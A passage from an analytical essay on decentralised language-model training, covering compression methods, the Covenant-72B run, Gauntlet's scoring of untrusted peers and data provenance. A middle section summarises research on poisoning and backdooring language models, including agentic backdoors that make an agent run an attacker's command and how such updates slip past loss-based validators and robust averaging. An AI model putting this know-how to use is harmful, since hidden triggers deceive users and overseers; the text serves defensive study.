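SparseLoCo almost matched ordinary training with about a nine-hundredth of the traffic, and it beat DiLoCo even though DiLoCo sent every value. Sarfi and colleagues think this is because the remainder serves the same purpose as momentum. Removing momentum from DiLoCo raised its loss from 2.76 to 2.87. Adding top-k selection to DiLoCo while keeping its momentum made performance worse, perhaps because momentum kept amplifying the few values that had been large enough to send. Choosing the same number of values at random, instead of the largest ones, raised the loss from 2.70 to 2.98. Two bits per value worked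 as well as 32, but one bit ruined the model.

The same experiments also show that adding peers raises the loss. With 50 steps between synchronisations, SparseLoCo's best loss rose from 2.78 with eight copies to 2.88 with 32, while ordinary training stayed at 2.69. Covenant-72B sent about 1.6% of the values, and at that setting SparseLoCo did worse than DiLoCo at every number of copies tested. However, those models were tiny, and larger ones are affected less. When a model with 2 billion weights was trained with 16 copies and a higher share of values sent, the loss was 2.36, compared with 2.34 for ordinary training.

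### Splitting a model by layers

DiLoCo and SparseLoCo both require each peer to hold the whole model. A gaming computer cannot hold a model with tens of billions of weights, so some groups divide the model among peers. A neural network is a stack of layers, each working on the output of the one below. One peer can hold the first ten layers, another the next ten, and so on. The first peer runs the text through its layers and sends the results, called activations, to the second. After the last peer has computed the error, the corrections travel back through the chain.

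This requires data to cross the internet for every batch rather than once every 30 or 500 steps. The traffic affects large models less than small ones. If every layer becomes twice as wide, the activations double in size but the arithmetic quadruples, so a peer spends a smaller share of its time sending data. According to Epoch AI, Pluralis Research, where Long works, also compressed the activations by a factor of up to 100. Pluralis trained a model with 8 billion weights in this way, and another with 7.5 billion through a network of volunteers.

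The model in Long's "No-Off Problem" would have to be split in this way. These examples are about a ninth the size of Covenant-72B, and every peer in the Covenant-72B run held a complete copy of the model.

### What the Covenant-72B run achieved

Each peer needed at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are recent data-centre GPUs. A server with eight of them costs several hundred thousand dollars and draws up to about 14 kilowatts, roughly as much as eleven households. Contributors can rent such a server, and most of the servers in this run were probably in data centres. Lidin and colleagues therefore showed that a run can do without a single large data centre, but not that it can do without data centres altogether.

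In each round, a validator (a participant that scores the others) chose up to 20 updates to include. It included an average of 16.9, from about 24 active peers. At least 70 peers took part at some point in the run. Participation was lower than planned, so the organisers extended the training schedule to reach their token target. Each peer uploaded its update to an account with the cloud company Cloudflare, and the others downloaded it from there instead of connecting to that peer directly.

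Lidin and colleagues report that each round consisted of 20 minutes of computing and an average of 70 seconds of communication, so the GPUs were busy about 94.5% of the time. They say that no peer exceeded 110 megabits per second when uploading or 500 when downloading. These figures do not fit together if they describe one link per peer:

upload: 2 × 10⁹ bytes × 8 bits ÷ (110 × 10⁶ bits per second) ≈ 145 seconds

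download from 19 others: 19 × 2 × 10⁹ bytes × 8 bits ÷ (500 × 10⁶ bits per second) ≈ 608 seconds

They would roughly agree if each of a peer's eight GPUs had its own link of that speed, since the download would then take about 76 seconds, but that is a guess. The discrepancy does not undermine the method, because the GPUs would be working more than 60% of the time even if every round involved 12 or 13 minutes of communication.

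INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect's run of late 2024, is the natural comparison, though its model was about a seventh of the size. It used DiLoCo with 8-bit values, and its whitelisted peers trained for about 38 minutes between synchronisations. According to Lidin and colleagues, each synchronisation took 8.3 minutes (Epoch AI gives 7), so the GPUs were busy about 82% of the time. Nous Research's Consilience has 40 billion weights, and its peers, also whitelisted, used DeMo.

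Training compute makes it possible to compare runs of different sizes. For each token, every weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out the gradient takes about twice as many again, which brings the total to six:

training compute ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

Covenant-72B: 6 × 72.7 × 10⁹ × 1.1 × 10¹² ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP

Lidin and colleagues tested their model against the two earlier decentralised models and two trained in ordinary clusters, K2 from the open-source project LLM360 and Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 school and professional subjects, and guessing scores 25%. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage, and ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions.

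| | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 10 billion | 40 billion | 72 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens | 1 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| Compute (FLOP) | 6 × 10²² | 2.9 × 10²³ | 4.8 × 10²³ | 5.5 × 10²³ | 8.4 × 10²³ |
| Trained over | Internet | Internet | Internet | One cluster | One cluster |
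| Open to anyone | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| MMLU | 32.7% | 24.2% | 67.1% | 65.5% | 65.6% |
| HellaSwag | 70.3% | 63.7% | 80.6% | 82.9% | 84.3% |
| ARC-Challenge | 44.8% | 31.1% | 56.8% | 53.8% | 57.4% |

Covenant-72B is the first of the three decentralised models to compete with conventional ones of its size. Size alone is not enough, since Consilience had almost five times the compute of INTELLECT-1 but scored lower on all seven tests that Lidin and colleagues ran, and no better than guessing on MMLU. They tested a version from Consilience's first run, and its low scores may come from its data or training recipe rather than from training over the internet.

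Covenant-72B matched LLaMA-2-70B with little more than half the compute, but this is weak evidence of how well training over the internet works. Meta released LLaMA-2-70B in July 2023, and developers have since learned to filter web text much better. Covenant-72B benefited from this progress through DCLM, a filtered public dataset. OpenAI had already reported 86.4% on MMLU for GPT-4 in March 2023, though it showed the model five worked examples first. After fine-tuning, Covenant-72B solved 63.9% of a set of school mathematics problems, against 79.0% for the chat version of K2, but did better than K2 on harder mathematics and on following instructions.

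A fair test would train the same model on the same data in an ordinary cluster. Nobody has done this, and Sarfi and colleagues say it would cost too much. The best controlled evidence is still their comparison at 2 billion weights, in which the loss from working over slow links was under 1%. Together with the benchmark scores, this makes a large hidden penalty at 72 billion weights unlikely.

### How far behind the frontier

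In July 2026, Sarfi and colleagues still described Covenant-72B as the largest run of its kind. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest completed decentralised runs had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1,000 times less than the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4.

Epoch AI found that the compute of decentralised runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20 times a year, while the largest conventional runs were growing about five times a year. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four every year and close in around five and a half years. But the long-run average starts from very small experiments, and recent growth looks slower. Covenant-72B used eight times the compute of INTELLECT-1 and came about 15 months later, or roughly fivefold growth a year. At that rate decentralised training would only grow as fast as the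 largest conventional runs, so the gap would not close. This estimate rests on just two runs, though they are the two that produced working models of their size.

The number of machines is a bigger constraint than the methods. Covenant-72B's reported settings show how fast its network was. Each peer processed 192 passages of 2,048 tokens at each of 30 steps, which comes to 11.8 million tokens in 20 minutes:

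6 × 72.7 × 10⁹ × 11.8 × 10⁶ ÷ 1,200 seconds ≈ 4.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second

Twenty such peers perform about 9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, and at the average level of participation the whole run would take about 80 days. Epoch AI put the same network's speed at 9 × 10¹⁷, ten times as much, and concluded that a leading data centre was about 300 times faster. By Lidin and colleagues' figures, it was about 3,500 times faster.

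Epoch AI looked at two precedents to estimate how large a network of strangers could become. Folding@home peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. A network that fast could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, comparable to the compute used to train GPT-4. Bitcoin's miners own about $30 billion worth of equipment. That much money would buy an AI site drawing about a gigawatt, enough for a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI concludes that decentralised networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, but that they are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

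Both precedents are optimistic guides to how much hardware a training network could gather. Folding@home's volunteers worked on separate pieces of a problem, mostly on home computers that could not hold a copy of Covenant-72B. Bitcoin's miners buy their equipment because the network pays them in a currency they can sell at once, and a training network would need an equally dependable way to pay. The world certainly has enough hardware. Epoch AI counted the equivalent of 15.7 million H100 GPUs, of which the largest single site had less than 2%. But the owners have other uses for their GPUs, and a training network would have to offer them more than those uses are worth.

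In December 2026, the gap between decentralised training and the frontier turned out to be smaller than outsiders had thought. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the company's record of how its models had improved. A Chinese news report on the release, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), explains that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some of the most capable models of their time, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. 10²⁶ FLOP is about 200 times the compute used to train Covenant-72B.

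backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the figure includes post-training, which makes it more striking. But "most" leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying there, points out that Anthropic's largest models may have exceeded 10²⁶, and guesses 3 × 10²⁶ for one of them. That would be about 600 times as much computation as Covenant-72B used.

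Kaplan also thinks that a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run, because training methods are improving quickly. If so, the compute that decentralised groups need to reach the frontier would stop rising at 10²⁶ FLOP. If their runs grew 20-fold a year from the compute used for Covenant-72B, they would reach that level in less than two years. At fivefold a year, they would need a little over three. This also matters for safety laws, some of which use 10²⁶ FLOP as their compute threshold.

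Reaching that number would still be hard. At Covenant-72B's training speed, 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 37 years. Finishing in 100 days would require around 2,700 peers of the same kind instead of 20, and more once the efficiency lost by adding peers is counted.

Equal compute would not produce an equal model either. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, and a public network can use only the algorithms its developers know. Developing better ones takes compute beyond that used in any single training run. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because laboratories need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, a form of post-training. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion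 in the third quarter of 2026. That is about 70 times what Kryś and colleagues estimate investors had put into decentralised-training startups by mid-2025. So the disclosure makes a single large run look more attainable, but it does much less to make frontier quality attainable.

### Fine-tuning a model that somebody else has trained

Someone who wants a capable model outside a company's control may not need to pre-train one. Many developers publish their weights, and anyone can download a finished model and continue training it on other data. This takes far less computing. The 108 gigabytes of text in Books3 come to roughly 27 billion tokens at four bytes each. Training a 72-billion-weight model on all of it once would take:

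6 × 72.7 × 10⁹ × 27 × 10⁹ ≈ 1.2 × 10²² FLOP

A single Covenant-72B peer could do that in about a month, without other peers, a validator or a way to compress updates. Lidin and colleagues fine-tuned the finished Covenant-72B without the network.

Post-training can also improve a model a great deal. In Kaplan's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later models o1 and o3 had almost identical scores for raw text prediction after pre-training. But according to 机器之心, they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index that Anthropic uses to combine many capability tests. Kaplan uses the example to show what large-scale reinforcement learning adds. In this kind of training, a model makes many attempts at a problem, software scores them, and the developers adjust the weights to make the better attempts more likely.

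Reinforcement learning suits slow connections better than pre-training does, because producing the attempts takes much of the computing and peers can do it separately. They send back short pieces of text instead of gradients, and their copies of the model can be a few steps out of date with little harm. In 2025, Prime Intellect, a leading advocate of decentralised training, used more than 800 machines in this way to train INTELLECT-2. It started from QwQ-32B, a model published by the Chinese company Alibaba. The machines producing attempts did about four times as much computing as those updating the weights. Prime Intellect also started from an existing model for the larger INTELLECT-3, but trained it on a centralised cluster.

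Fine-tuning is much easier than decentralised pre-training for anyone who mainly wants a good model or wants to add particular works to one. It is also harder to notice than a public training run with dozens of peers. But it depends on companies continuing to release strong models, which Long expects them to stop doing as costs rise. It also relies on pre-training by a developer that a court can usually name. A fine-tuned model contains whatever that developer copied as well as whatever the fine-tuner added, and only decentralised pre-training would remove the company's role in the original copying.

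## Coordinating contributors who may drop out or cheat

Small updates and powerful machines don't settle whether strangers can train a good model together. They also have to cooperate, although none of them has reason to trust the others. A peer can let a run down in four ways:

- **Departure:** it leaves before the run ends.
- **Slowness:** it stays, but finishes its work late.
- **Free-riding:** it claims a reward for work it hasn't done.
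- **Sabotage:** it sends an update meant to damage the model or change its behaviour.

Contributors who drop out or run slowly mostly delay training, while free-riders waste money and a place in the average. Sabotage can be worse because the finished model may still look good.

### Peers that leave or fall behind

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google DeepMind and Google Research, describes a single method for handling both contributors that drop out and contributors that are slow. Several groups of chips train their own copies of the model at their own pace. A central synchroniser waits for results from a minimum number of groups, waits briefly for the others if there is time to spare, and then averages the results it has received. Groups that have processed more text count for more in the average, and a group that missed the deadline picks up the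 new weights when it returns.

The team simulated 2.4 million chips that each failed once a year on average, so there was a failure about every 13 seconds. Conventional training that carried on without the failed machines spent 40% of its time on useful work. With the chips split into 16 independent groups, the figure was 86%. But Google designed the method for machines it controls. The synchroniser accepts without checking each group's report of how much text it has processed, so a stranger could submit a false report.

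Hardware failures are a small problem for a run the size of Covenant-72B, and contributors who decide to leave are a bigger concern. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) calculates a rate of one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours from Meta's Llama records. At that rate, a peer with eight GPUs would have a failure about every 260 days, and a network of 20 such peers would have one every 13 days.

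The Covenant-72B organisers kept a few more peers active than the 20 places available, so that another could step in when one left. But according to Lidin and colleagues, the validator used only 16.9 of the 24.4 updates in an average round. About three places were left empty even though spare updates were available, which suggests that many of the unused updates failed the validator's checks.

Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 peers by their identifiers on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly. They call 70 a minimum because an identifier can pass from one participant to another. But one person can also register several identifiers, so the number of people may have been lower.

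Because low turnout made extra rounds necessary, the organisers also changed the schedule for the learning rate, the step size for each correction. Developers usually lower this rate as a run goes on. On the original schedule, it would have reached its minimum with much of the text still unused. The organisers therefore held it constant for 13,500 steps, or nearly a week, before lowering it again.

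### How Gauntlet scores contributions

Covenant-72B ran on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays contributors in its own digital tokens. Its scoring system, Gauntlet, comes from Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, who first used it to train a model with 1.2 billion weights. A round works as follows:

1. Peers train their copies and upload their pseudo-gradients during a short window. The validator ignores anything that arrives outside it.
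2. The validator runs quick checks on many peers, or on all of them in Covenant-72B. It checks that each update arrived on time and in the right format. It also compares a few of the peer's weights with its own to see whether the peer's copy is up to date. In the 2025 run, a peer failed if its copy was more than about three updates out of step, and each failure cut its score by a quarter.
3. The validator picks a few peers at random and measures the model's loss on a small sample of text, before and after applying each peer's update.
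4. It ranks those peers by how much their updates helped, and adjusts a running rating for each. The ratings come from OpenSkill, which resembles a chess rating but handles many players at once.
5. It combines this rating with a check that the peer trained on its assigned data, and chooses the highest scorers. There were 15 places in the 2025 run and 20 in Covenant-72B.
6. In Covenant-72B, the software then scales each chosen update relative to the median norm, the norm being the overall size of an update. Without this, a peer could multiply its update by 1,000 and drown out everyone else.

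The measurement in step 3 is:

loss score = loss(current weights) − loss(current weights − β × update)

β is a small number that keeps the trial step short. If the loss falls from 2.500 to 2.498, the update scores 0.002, and a harmful update gets a negative score. A peer's score varies a lot from round to round even when its behaviour doesn't change, but the ranking of the peers is steadier, so the validator keeps a rating instead of adding up the scores.

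In simulations, a peer that processed twice as much text as the others rose in the ratings, and one three rounds behind fell. The real run lasted 20,000 rounds and was open to anyone. The resulting model scored 51.0% on HellaSwag, the same as a model the researchers trained conventionally for the same number of steps. The comparison is loose because nobody knows how much text the peers processed. Lidin and colleagues estimate 100 to 200 billion tokens, compared with 120 billion for the conventional model.

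Gauntlet rates peers mainly on their record. In the 2025 run, the validators could measure the loss for only five peers per round, so at least ten of the 15 updates in every average were not tested this way. A peer could behave well for weeks and then send a harmful update. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that one bad update can get in before the peer's rating falls, and that the system may never detect some malicious peers.

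### Claiming a reward without doing the work

The easiest way to cheat is to copy an update. Every peer can download the others' updates, so a free-rider can submit someone else's as its own. It can also register twice and submit the same update under both names. Either trick would pass a test of whether the update lowers the loss. To counter this, Gauntlet gives peers different text to train on and checks whether each peer's update helps more on its assigned text than on other text, which is generally not true of a copied update.

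The rule for paying contributors matters as much as the test of their updates. *Tokenized Reward Systems for Federated Learning* (2026) describes a small experiment in which 30 participants trained a network with about 44,000 weights to recognise handwritten digits. Five of them cheated by sending zeros, random noise or old updates. When payment rose with the quality of an update, participants who sent noise earned almost nothing. When everyone above a fixed pass mark received an equal share, those who sent noise began to pass late in training and earned as much as honest participants.

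A stricter approach is to repeat some of the work. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) describes a Bittensor system that splits a model by layers. Its validators secretly choose a participant, rerun part of its training and compare the results. This catches anyone who skips the work, but everyone must follow the same procedure exactly. Quinque and colleagues accept that this leaves participants no freedom to improve the training method. Gauntlet allows such improvements because it measures only whether an update helps, but this leaves more room for harmful updates.

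### Updates that improve the model and hide something

Data poisoning means adding material to a model's training data to make it misbehave. The aim is often a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A malicious peer has even more freedom because it controls its own machine, so it can train on any data or alter its update directly.

A loss test is poor protection against backdoors because it measures only the model's average improvement on the validator's sample. Suppose an update lowers the loss on ordinary text by 0.002 and also makes the model misbehave after a rare phrase. If the phrase isn't in the sample, the update scores 0.002, the same as it would without the backdoor.

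A cheating contributor may need very little poisoned data to corrupt a model. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest dataset. One Covenant-72B peer processed 28 times as many tokens in a single round.

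Gibberish is a fairly harmless result, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive post-training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, using a more dangerous backdoor meant to make an agent run an attacker's command. They pre-trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then used clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer. With a trigger that could occur naturally on the victim's machine, the largest model, with 4 billion weights, ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts. The smallest did so on 13.1%. With a rare trigger, the largest model did so on only 10.5%.

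The poisoning did not show up on standard benchmarks, where the poisoned models with 4 billion weights averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%. Hu and colleagues used about 100 million tokens of poison, far more than Souly and colleagues did, but their attack still sometimes worked on their largest model when one token in 200,000 was poison, or about 500,000 tokens.

Later training on clean data can remove a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers planted a backdoor during fine-tuning, and later training on clean examples of preferred answers deactivated it. Souly and colleagues also found that further clean training gradually weakened a backdoor. How long a backdoor lasts seems to depend on when and how the attacker planted it, so an organiser can't count on later training to remove it.

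Companies that train on public web text also face poisoned documents, but decentralised training adds the risk of a malicious participant. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) examined this risk. Ersoy and Blagoev work at Gensyn, which has a commercial interest in making such training safe. The team split a model with 1 billion weights into four parts and gave the attacker one of the middle parts, with no access to the training text. After fine-tuning, the model complied with 94% of harmful requests that contained the attacker's trigger, compared with 20% after fine-tuning without an attack. Its loss on ordinary text barely changed. Further safety training reduced the compliance rate only to about 60%.

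None of these experiments used a model as large as Covenant-72B, or passed the poison through updates that a validator scored and the software compressed and averaged with others. Those steps might weaken an attack. But *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that averaging can also spread a backdoor to honest participants who never saw the poisoned data. It adds that existing methods for screening other participants' updates were designed for classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, not for language models.

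Reinforcement learning is easier to protect, because peers can send text instead of changes to the weights. *Hail to the Thief* (2025) describes attacks in which participants submit malicious answers for the others to learn from. Two defences worked well. One checks the probability the model itself assigns to an answer, and the other uses another language model to judge the answer. They stopped up to 100% of the attacks, except one that used very long answers, which a length limit can control.

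### Robust averaging and its limits

Another defence, called robust averaging, is to combine the updates in a way that limits the effect of a few bad ones. Suppose five peers propose changing a weight by 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 100. The average is 20.8, but the median is 1.0. Some methods take the median for each weight separately. Others use the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. Krum picks the single update closest to its neighbours.

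These methods assume that honest updates resemble one another, which may not be true if peers hold different data. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives a simple example. If six of eleven honest peers propose −1 and the other five propose +1, the average is about −0.09. The median is −1, so the five peers that proposed +1 have no effect on it.

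The paper's test used 20 machines, none of them attackers, learning to recognise handwritten digits. Some digits were much rarer than others in the data. The paper's remedy, bucketing, shuffles the updates and averages them in pairs before applying the robust method.

| Method | Accuracy, similar data | Accuracy, different data | Different data, with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% |
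| Krum | 98.0% | 89.9% | 93.3% |
| Median for each weight | 97.7% | 80.4% | 95.6% |
| Geometric median | 98.6% | 82.6% | 97.3% |

When the machines held different data, the defences worked worse than no defence, because the models learned the common digits at the expense of the rare ones. Attackers can exploit this without sending anything suspicious. In another test, five of 25 machines copied one honest machine, and the median's accuracy fell to 64.3%, while the plain average reached 92.7%. Bucketing raised the median's accuracy to 78.6%, but it also lets one bad update spoil the whole pair.

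Karimireddy and colleagues also proved a limit that no method can avoid in the worst case:

smallest guaranteed error ∝ share of attackers × variation among honest peers

An unusual update may come from an attacker or from an honest peer with unusual data, and sometimes the update alone isn't enough to tell which. This problem goes away if the model is large enough to fit everyone's data at once, because honest peers' updates then become more alike as training goes on, and attackers' updates stand out. But these results concern overall accuracy, which a backdoor can leave unchanged.

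Robust methods also need an honest majority, as *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) sets out. In a permissionless run, this means a majority of registered identities, and one attacker can register many. Gauntlet instead relies on ratings and limits the size of updates. It also helps that Gauntlet's peers draw their text from one shared dataset, which makes honest updates similar. Sabotage would be much harder to spot if every peer brought its own private data, as in the third premise of the escape argument.

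### Tokens or volunteers

Folding@home attracted about 280,000 GPUs at its peak without paying for them, according to Kryś and colleagues. Volunteers who want a project to succeed have little reason to fake their work, but most of them own ordinary computers. Covenant-72B needed peers with eight data-centre GPUs each, and few people would provide those for months without pay. Paying in tokens makes such contributions plausible, but it also attracts people who care only about the tokens, so a paid network needs a lot of checking.

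Contributors who are paid according to a score try to raise that score. Lidin and colleagues suggest that some peers in the 2025 run may have adjusted their settings to lower the loss immediately, which is not necessarily best for the finished model. To discourage people from splitting their machines among many identities, they also squared the scores before dividing the reward. If one strong peer scores 10 points above the minimum and two weaker peers each score 5 points above it, the strong peer earns 100 shares and the weaker peers earn 25 each. This favours contributors with a lot of hardware.

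An earlier Bittensor project for training complete models paid only the winner, and Quinque and colleagues report that participants hoarded their models instead of cooperating. Bittensor nevertheless returned to paying only the winner after Covenant AI left in April 2026. dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes the resulting contest, in which participants trained challengers to the current best model however they liked. A challenger replaced that model if it had a clearly lower loss on the same text. TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking* reports that the participant with the current best model received all of the project's tokens.

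Over 70 days, 203 of 2,163 challengers won. The best model, with 8.6 billion weights, scored 75.3% on MMLU, compared with 67.1% for the much larger Covenant-72B. But contributors chose their own training data, and the organisers document no check for benchmark questions in it, so the score may partly reflect memorised answers. Each challenger was also one contributor's work, so the contest never combined participants' computing power, and more than 90% of the challengers were discarded. A winner with a backdoor would have passed it to every later challenger that started from its weights.

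Token payments also expose a project to disputes about money. TAO Daily, a trade site that covers Bittensor, reports that Covenant AI sold $10 million of tokens when it left. The developer who launched Teutonic then told people not to buy the project's token, because someone from the old team still controlled it. A volunteer project can also lose its leaders, but its contributors don't lose income when that happens.

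### How much central judgement remains

The working systems let strangers do most of the computing, but a few people still decide what counts as good work. In the 2025 Gauntlet run, several validators could influence payments, but the one with the most tokens at stake chose which peers' updates to use. It also supplied the official copy of the model to newcomers. Lidin and colleagues had tried letting copies of the model drift apart, but then couldn't tell whether a poor score came from a bad update or from the mismatch. They say later versions could share out the validator's remaining tasks.

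IOTA is more centralised. Its coordinator assigns layers, decides when to merge the work and can observe every exchange, which its designers considered necessary for checking participants. Teutonic's organisers let contributors choose their own methods, but they set the mixture of text used to judge challengers and changed it as the models improved. They also named the 191st winner as the best model, although 12 later challengers had won under the contest's rule.

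Some decisions would be hard to reduce to a rule. Late in the Covenant-72B run, progress stalled, and the organisers cut the size of each shared update by about a third, which helped. Somebody had to notice the problem, work out a remedy and get every peer to adopt it. Strangers can produce a good model together, as the second premise claims, but so far they have done so under a small group that sets the rules and can change them during the run.

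## Who chooses and holds the training data

The people who set the rules for a decentralised run can also decide what text it uses. The third premise of the escape argument, that nobody decides this and participants train on whatever they like, is true or false depending on the project. In Covenant-72B, the organisers assigned the data, while in Teutonic-I the participants chose their own. Other projects let hospitals, publishers or countries keep their data and share only the weights they train on it. This can give data owners more control than handing their data to an AI company would.

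### Assigned data in Covenant-72B

The Covenant-72B organisers chose the training text themselves. About 1.09 trillion of the 1.1 trillion tokens came from DCLM, a filtered web dataset. For a short final phase, Lidin and colleagues used 14.2 billion tokens of higher-quality material. Roughly a quarter of this was instructions and another quarter was ordinary web text. The rest was synthetic web text, code and mathematics. They converted all the text to tokens in advance, divided it into files called shards and uploaded them to cloud storage. Peers then downloaded the shards assigned to them.

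Gauntlet's assigned-data check then compared how much each peer's update lowered the loss on its own text and on other text. In the 2025 version, the result fed into a running score:

new score = γ × old score + (1 − γ) × sign(improvement on assigned text − improvement on random text)

The sign is +1 if the update helped more on the assigned text and −1 if it helped less. γ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the score changes. With γ = 0.9, a peer that starts at zero and passes ten tests in a row reaches 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. A peer that ignores its assigned text passes about half the time, so its score stays near zero. The validator multiplied this score by the peer's rating, so a high rating was worth little to a peer that ignored its assigned text.

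Lidin and colleagues designed the test to catch copied and duplicate updates, and it is much less useful for catching forbidden data. It can show that a peer trained on its assigned text, but not that it trained on nothing else. Suppose an update lowers the loss by 0.004 on the assigned text and 0.002 on other text. If the peer had also trained on a few pirated novels, the second figure might be 0.0021, and the update would still pass. The 2025 rules required peers to use the assigned text but allowed them to add other text.

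Some Covenant-72B peers had more GPUs than the run required, so they had spare capacity. Each peer's update made up about a seventeenth of the average, which would dilute the effect of any hidden text, though a peer could use the same text over many rounds. Most peers probably had little reason to do this, because the validator measured improvement on samples of the organisers' own dataset, where more web text would usually have helped more than novels.

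The third premise is therefore mostly false for Covenant-72B. If the organisers had removed a book from the shards, every peer that followed the rules would have trained without it. However, the organisers could not prove that all the peers followed the rules.

### Free choice in Teutonic-I

Teutonic-I, Bittensor's contest to beat the current best model, ran from 2 June to 10 August 2026, and the lead changed 203 times in 2,163 duels. In each duel, software ran both models on the same 2,048-token passages and calculated the difference in loss on each one. It then resampled those differences 10,000 times to estimate how much of the challenger's advantage might be luck. The challenger won if a cautious estimate of its advantage exceeded 0.0015.

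This procedure did not depend on where the training data came from. A licensed copy and a pirated copy of a novel contain the same words, so a participant would have got the same result from training on either.

According to the model card from dendriteholdings, the organisers prescribed no training dataset and have not documented the names, licences or proportions of the 12 datasets they used to judge the models. They could document those 12 at any time because they chose them, but they never had a list of the training data to publish.

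The model they finally selected was the 191st winner. Participants trained challengers from the current best model, so the selected model's weights build on the work of up to 190 earlier winners. Only the person who trained each winner knows what text they used. Some entries had no description. Hippius' *ranupthestairs/teutonic-5gb7e4b4-v4* (2026) is the page for one such entry, which a pseudonymous account uploaded in June. It has 16 gigabytes of files but no README, the document in which developers normally describe a model.

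A complete account of the training data would need truthful records from every winner in the chain. If one of them lost the records or lied, the account would be incomplete and nobody could tell. No one person ever knew what all of Teutonic-I's training data was. AI companies often keep their training data secret, but somebody at the company usually knows what it was.

The third premise holds for this project, but only because the organisers wrote the rules that way. They could have required a list of sources with every challenger, even if they could not have verified it. They also influenced the choice of data indirectly, since participants had a reason to train on text similar to the judging datasets. Teutonic has since published the starting point for a 110-billion-weight successor that it plans to develop through the same competition. The starting weights are random, so unless the rules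 change, the model's training data will be undocumented from the first step.

### Federated learning

Federated learning trains a model on data that stays with its owners. Researchers at Google introduced it in 2017 for mobile phones. *Consortium Training* (Wampler, 2026) uses face recognition as an example. A company sends the current weights to millions of phones, each phone trains on its owner's photographs, which never leave the phone, and the company merges the resulting updates. DiLoCo is an adaptation of federated learning, and the IPFS system that Pappas and colleagues built is a form of it.

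In federated learning, the coordinator never sees the data. This helps a hospital that cannot legally send its patient records elsewhere, but it equally helps a participant who trains on pirated books. Federated learning therefore strengthens owners' control over data that only they hold, such as unpublished medical records, but does nothing about works that other people already have copies of, such as a bestselling novel that was in Books3.

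Once the coordinator has averaged everyone's updates, there is no simple way to remove one owner's contribution from the trained model.

### FlexOlmo and withdrawal

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, designed a model that allows owners to withdraw. Many of them work at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit. FlexOlmo is a mixture of experts, a model in which part of every layer consists of several interchangeable blocks, called experts. A small component called the router selects a few experts for each token. In FlexOlmo, each owner supplies one expert:

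1. A coordinator trains an ordinary model on public text. Ai2's had 7 billion weights and learned from a trillion tokens.
2. Each owner downloads this model, makes a second copy of its expert and trains only that copy on private data. The public expert and the rest of the model stay frozen.
3. Each owner also trains a short list of numbers, r, that tells the router what kind of text the new expert suits.
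4. The coordinator places all the experts side by side and combines the lists into one router.

The router scores expert i on a token as follows, where x is the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model:

score = rᵢ · x + bᵢ

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The number bᵢ is negative, so a private expert has to beat the public one by a margin, as a precaution because nobody has trained the private experts against one another. In the full model, the four highest-scoring experts process the token, and the model combines their outputs, giving more weight to higher scores.

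The frozen public expert is what makes the parts fit together, since every owner trains a new expert to work alongside the same partner. In a test with public text and three other datasets, the average score fell from 46.7 to 38.8 when the team omitted this step. A little extra tuning of the router on public text raised it to 47.8. The same test compared FlexOlmo with models that had no restrictions on pooling data:

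| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public text only | 36.9 |
| Separate models, predictions averaged | 43.4 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
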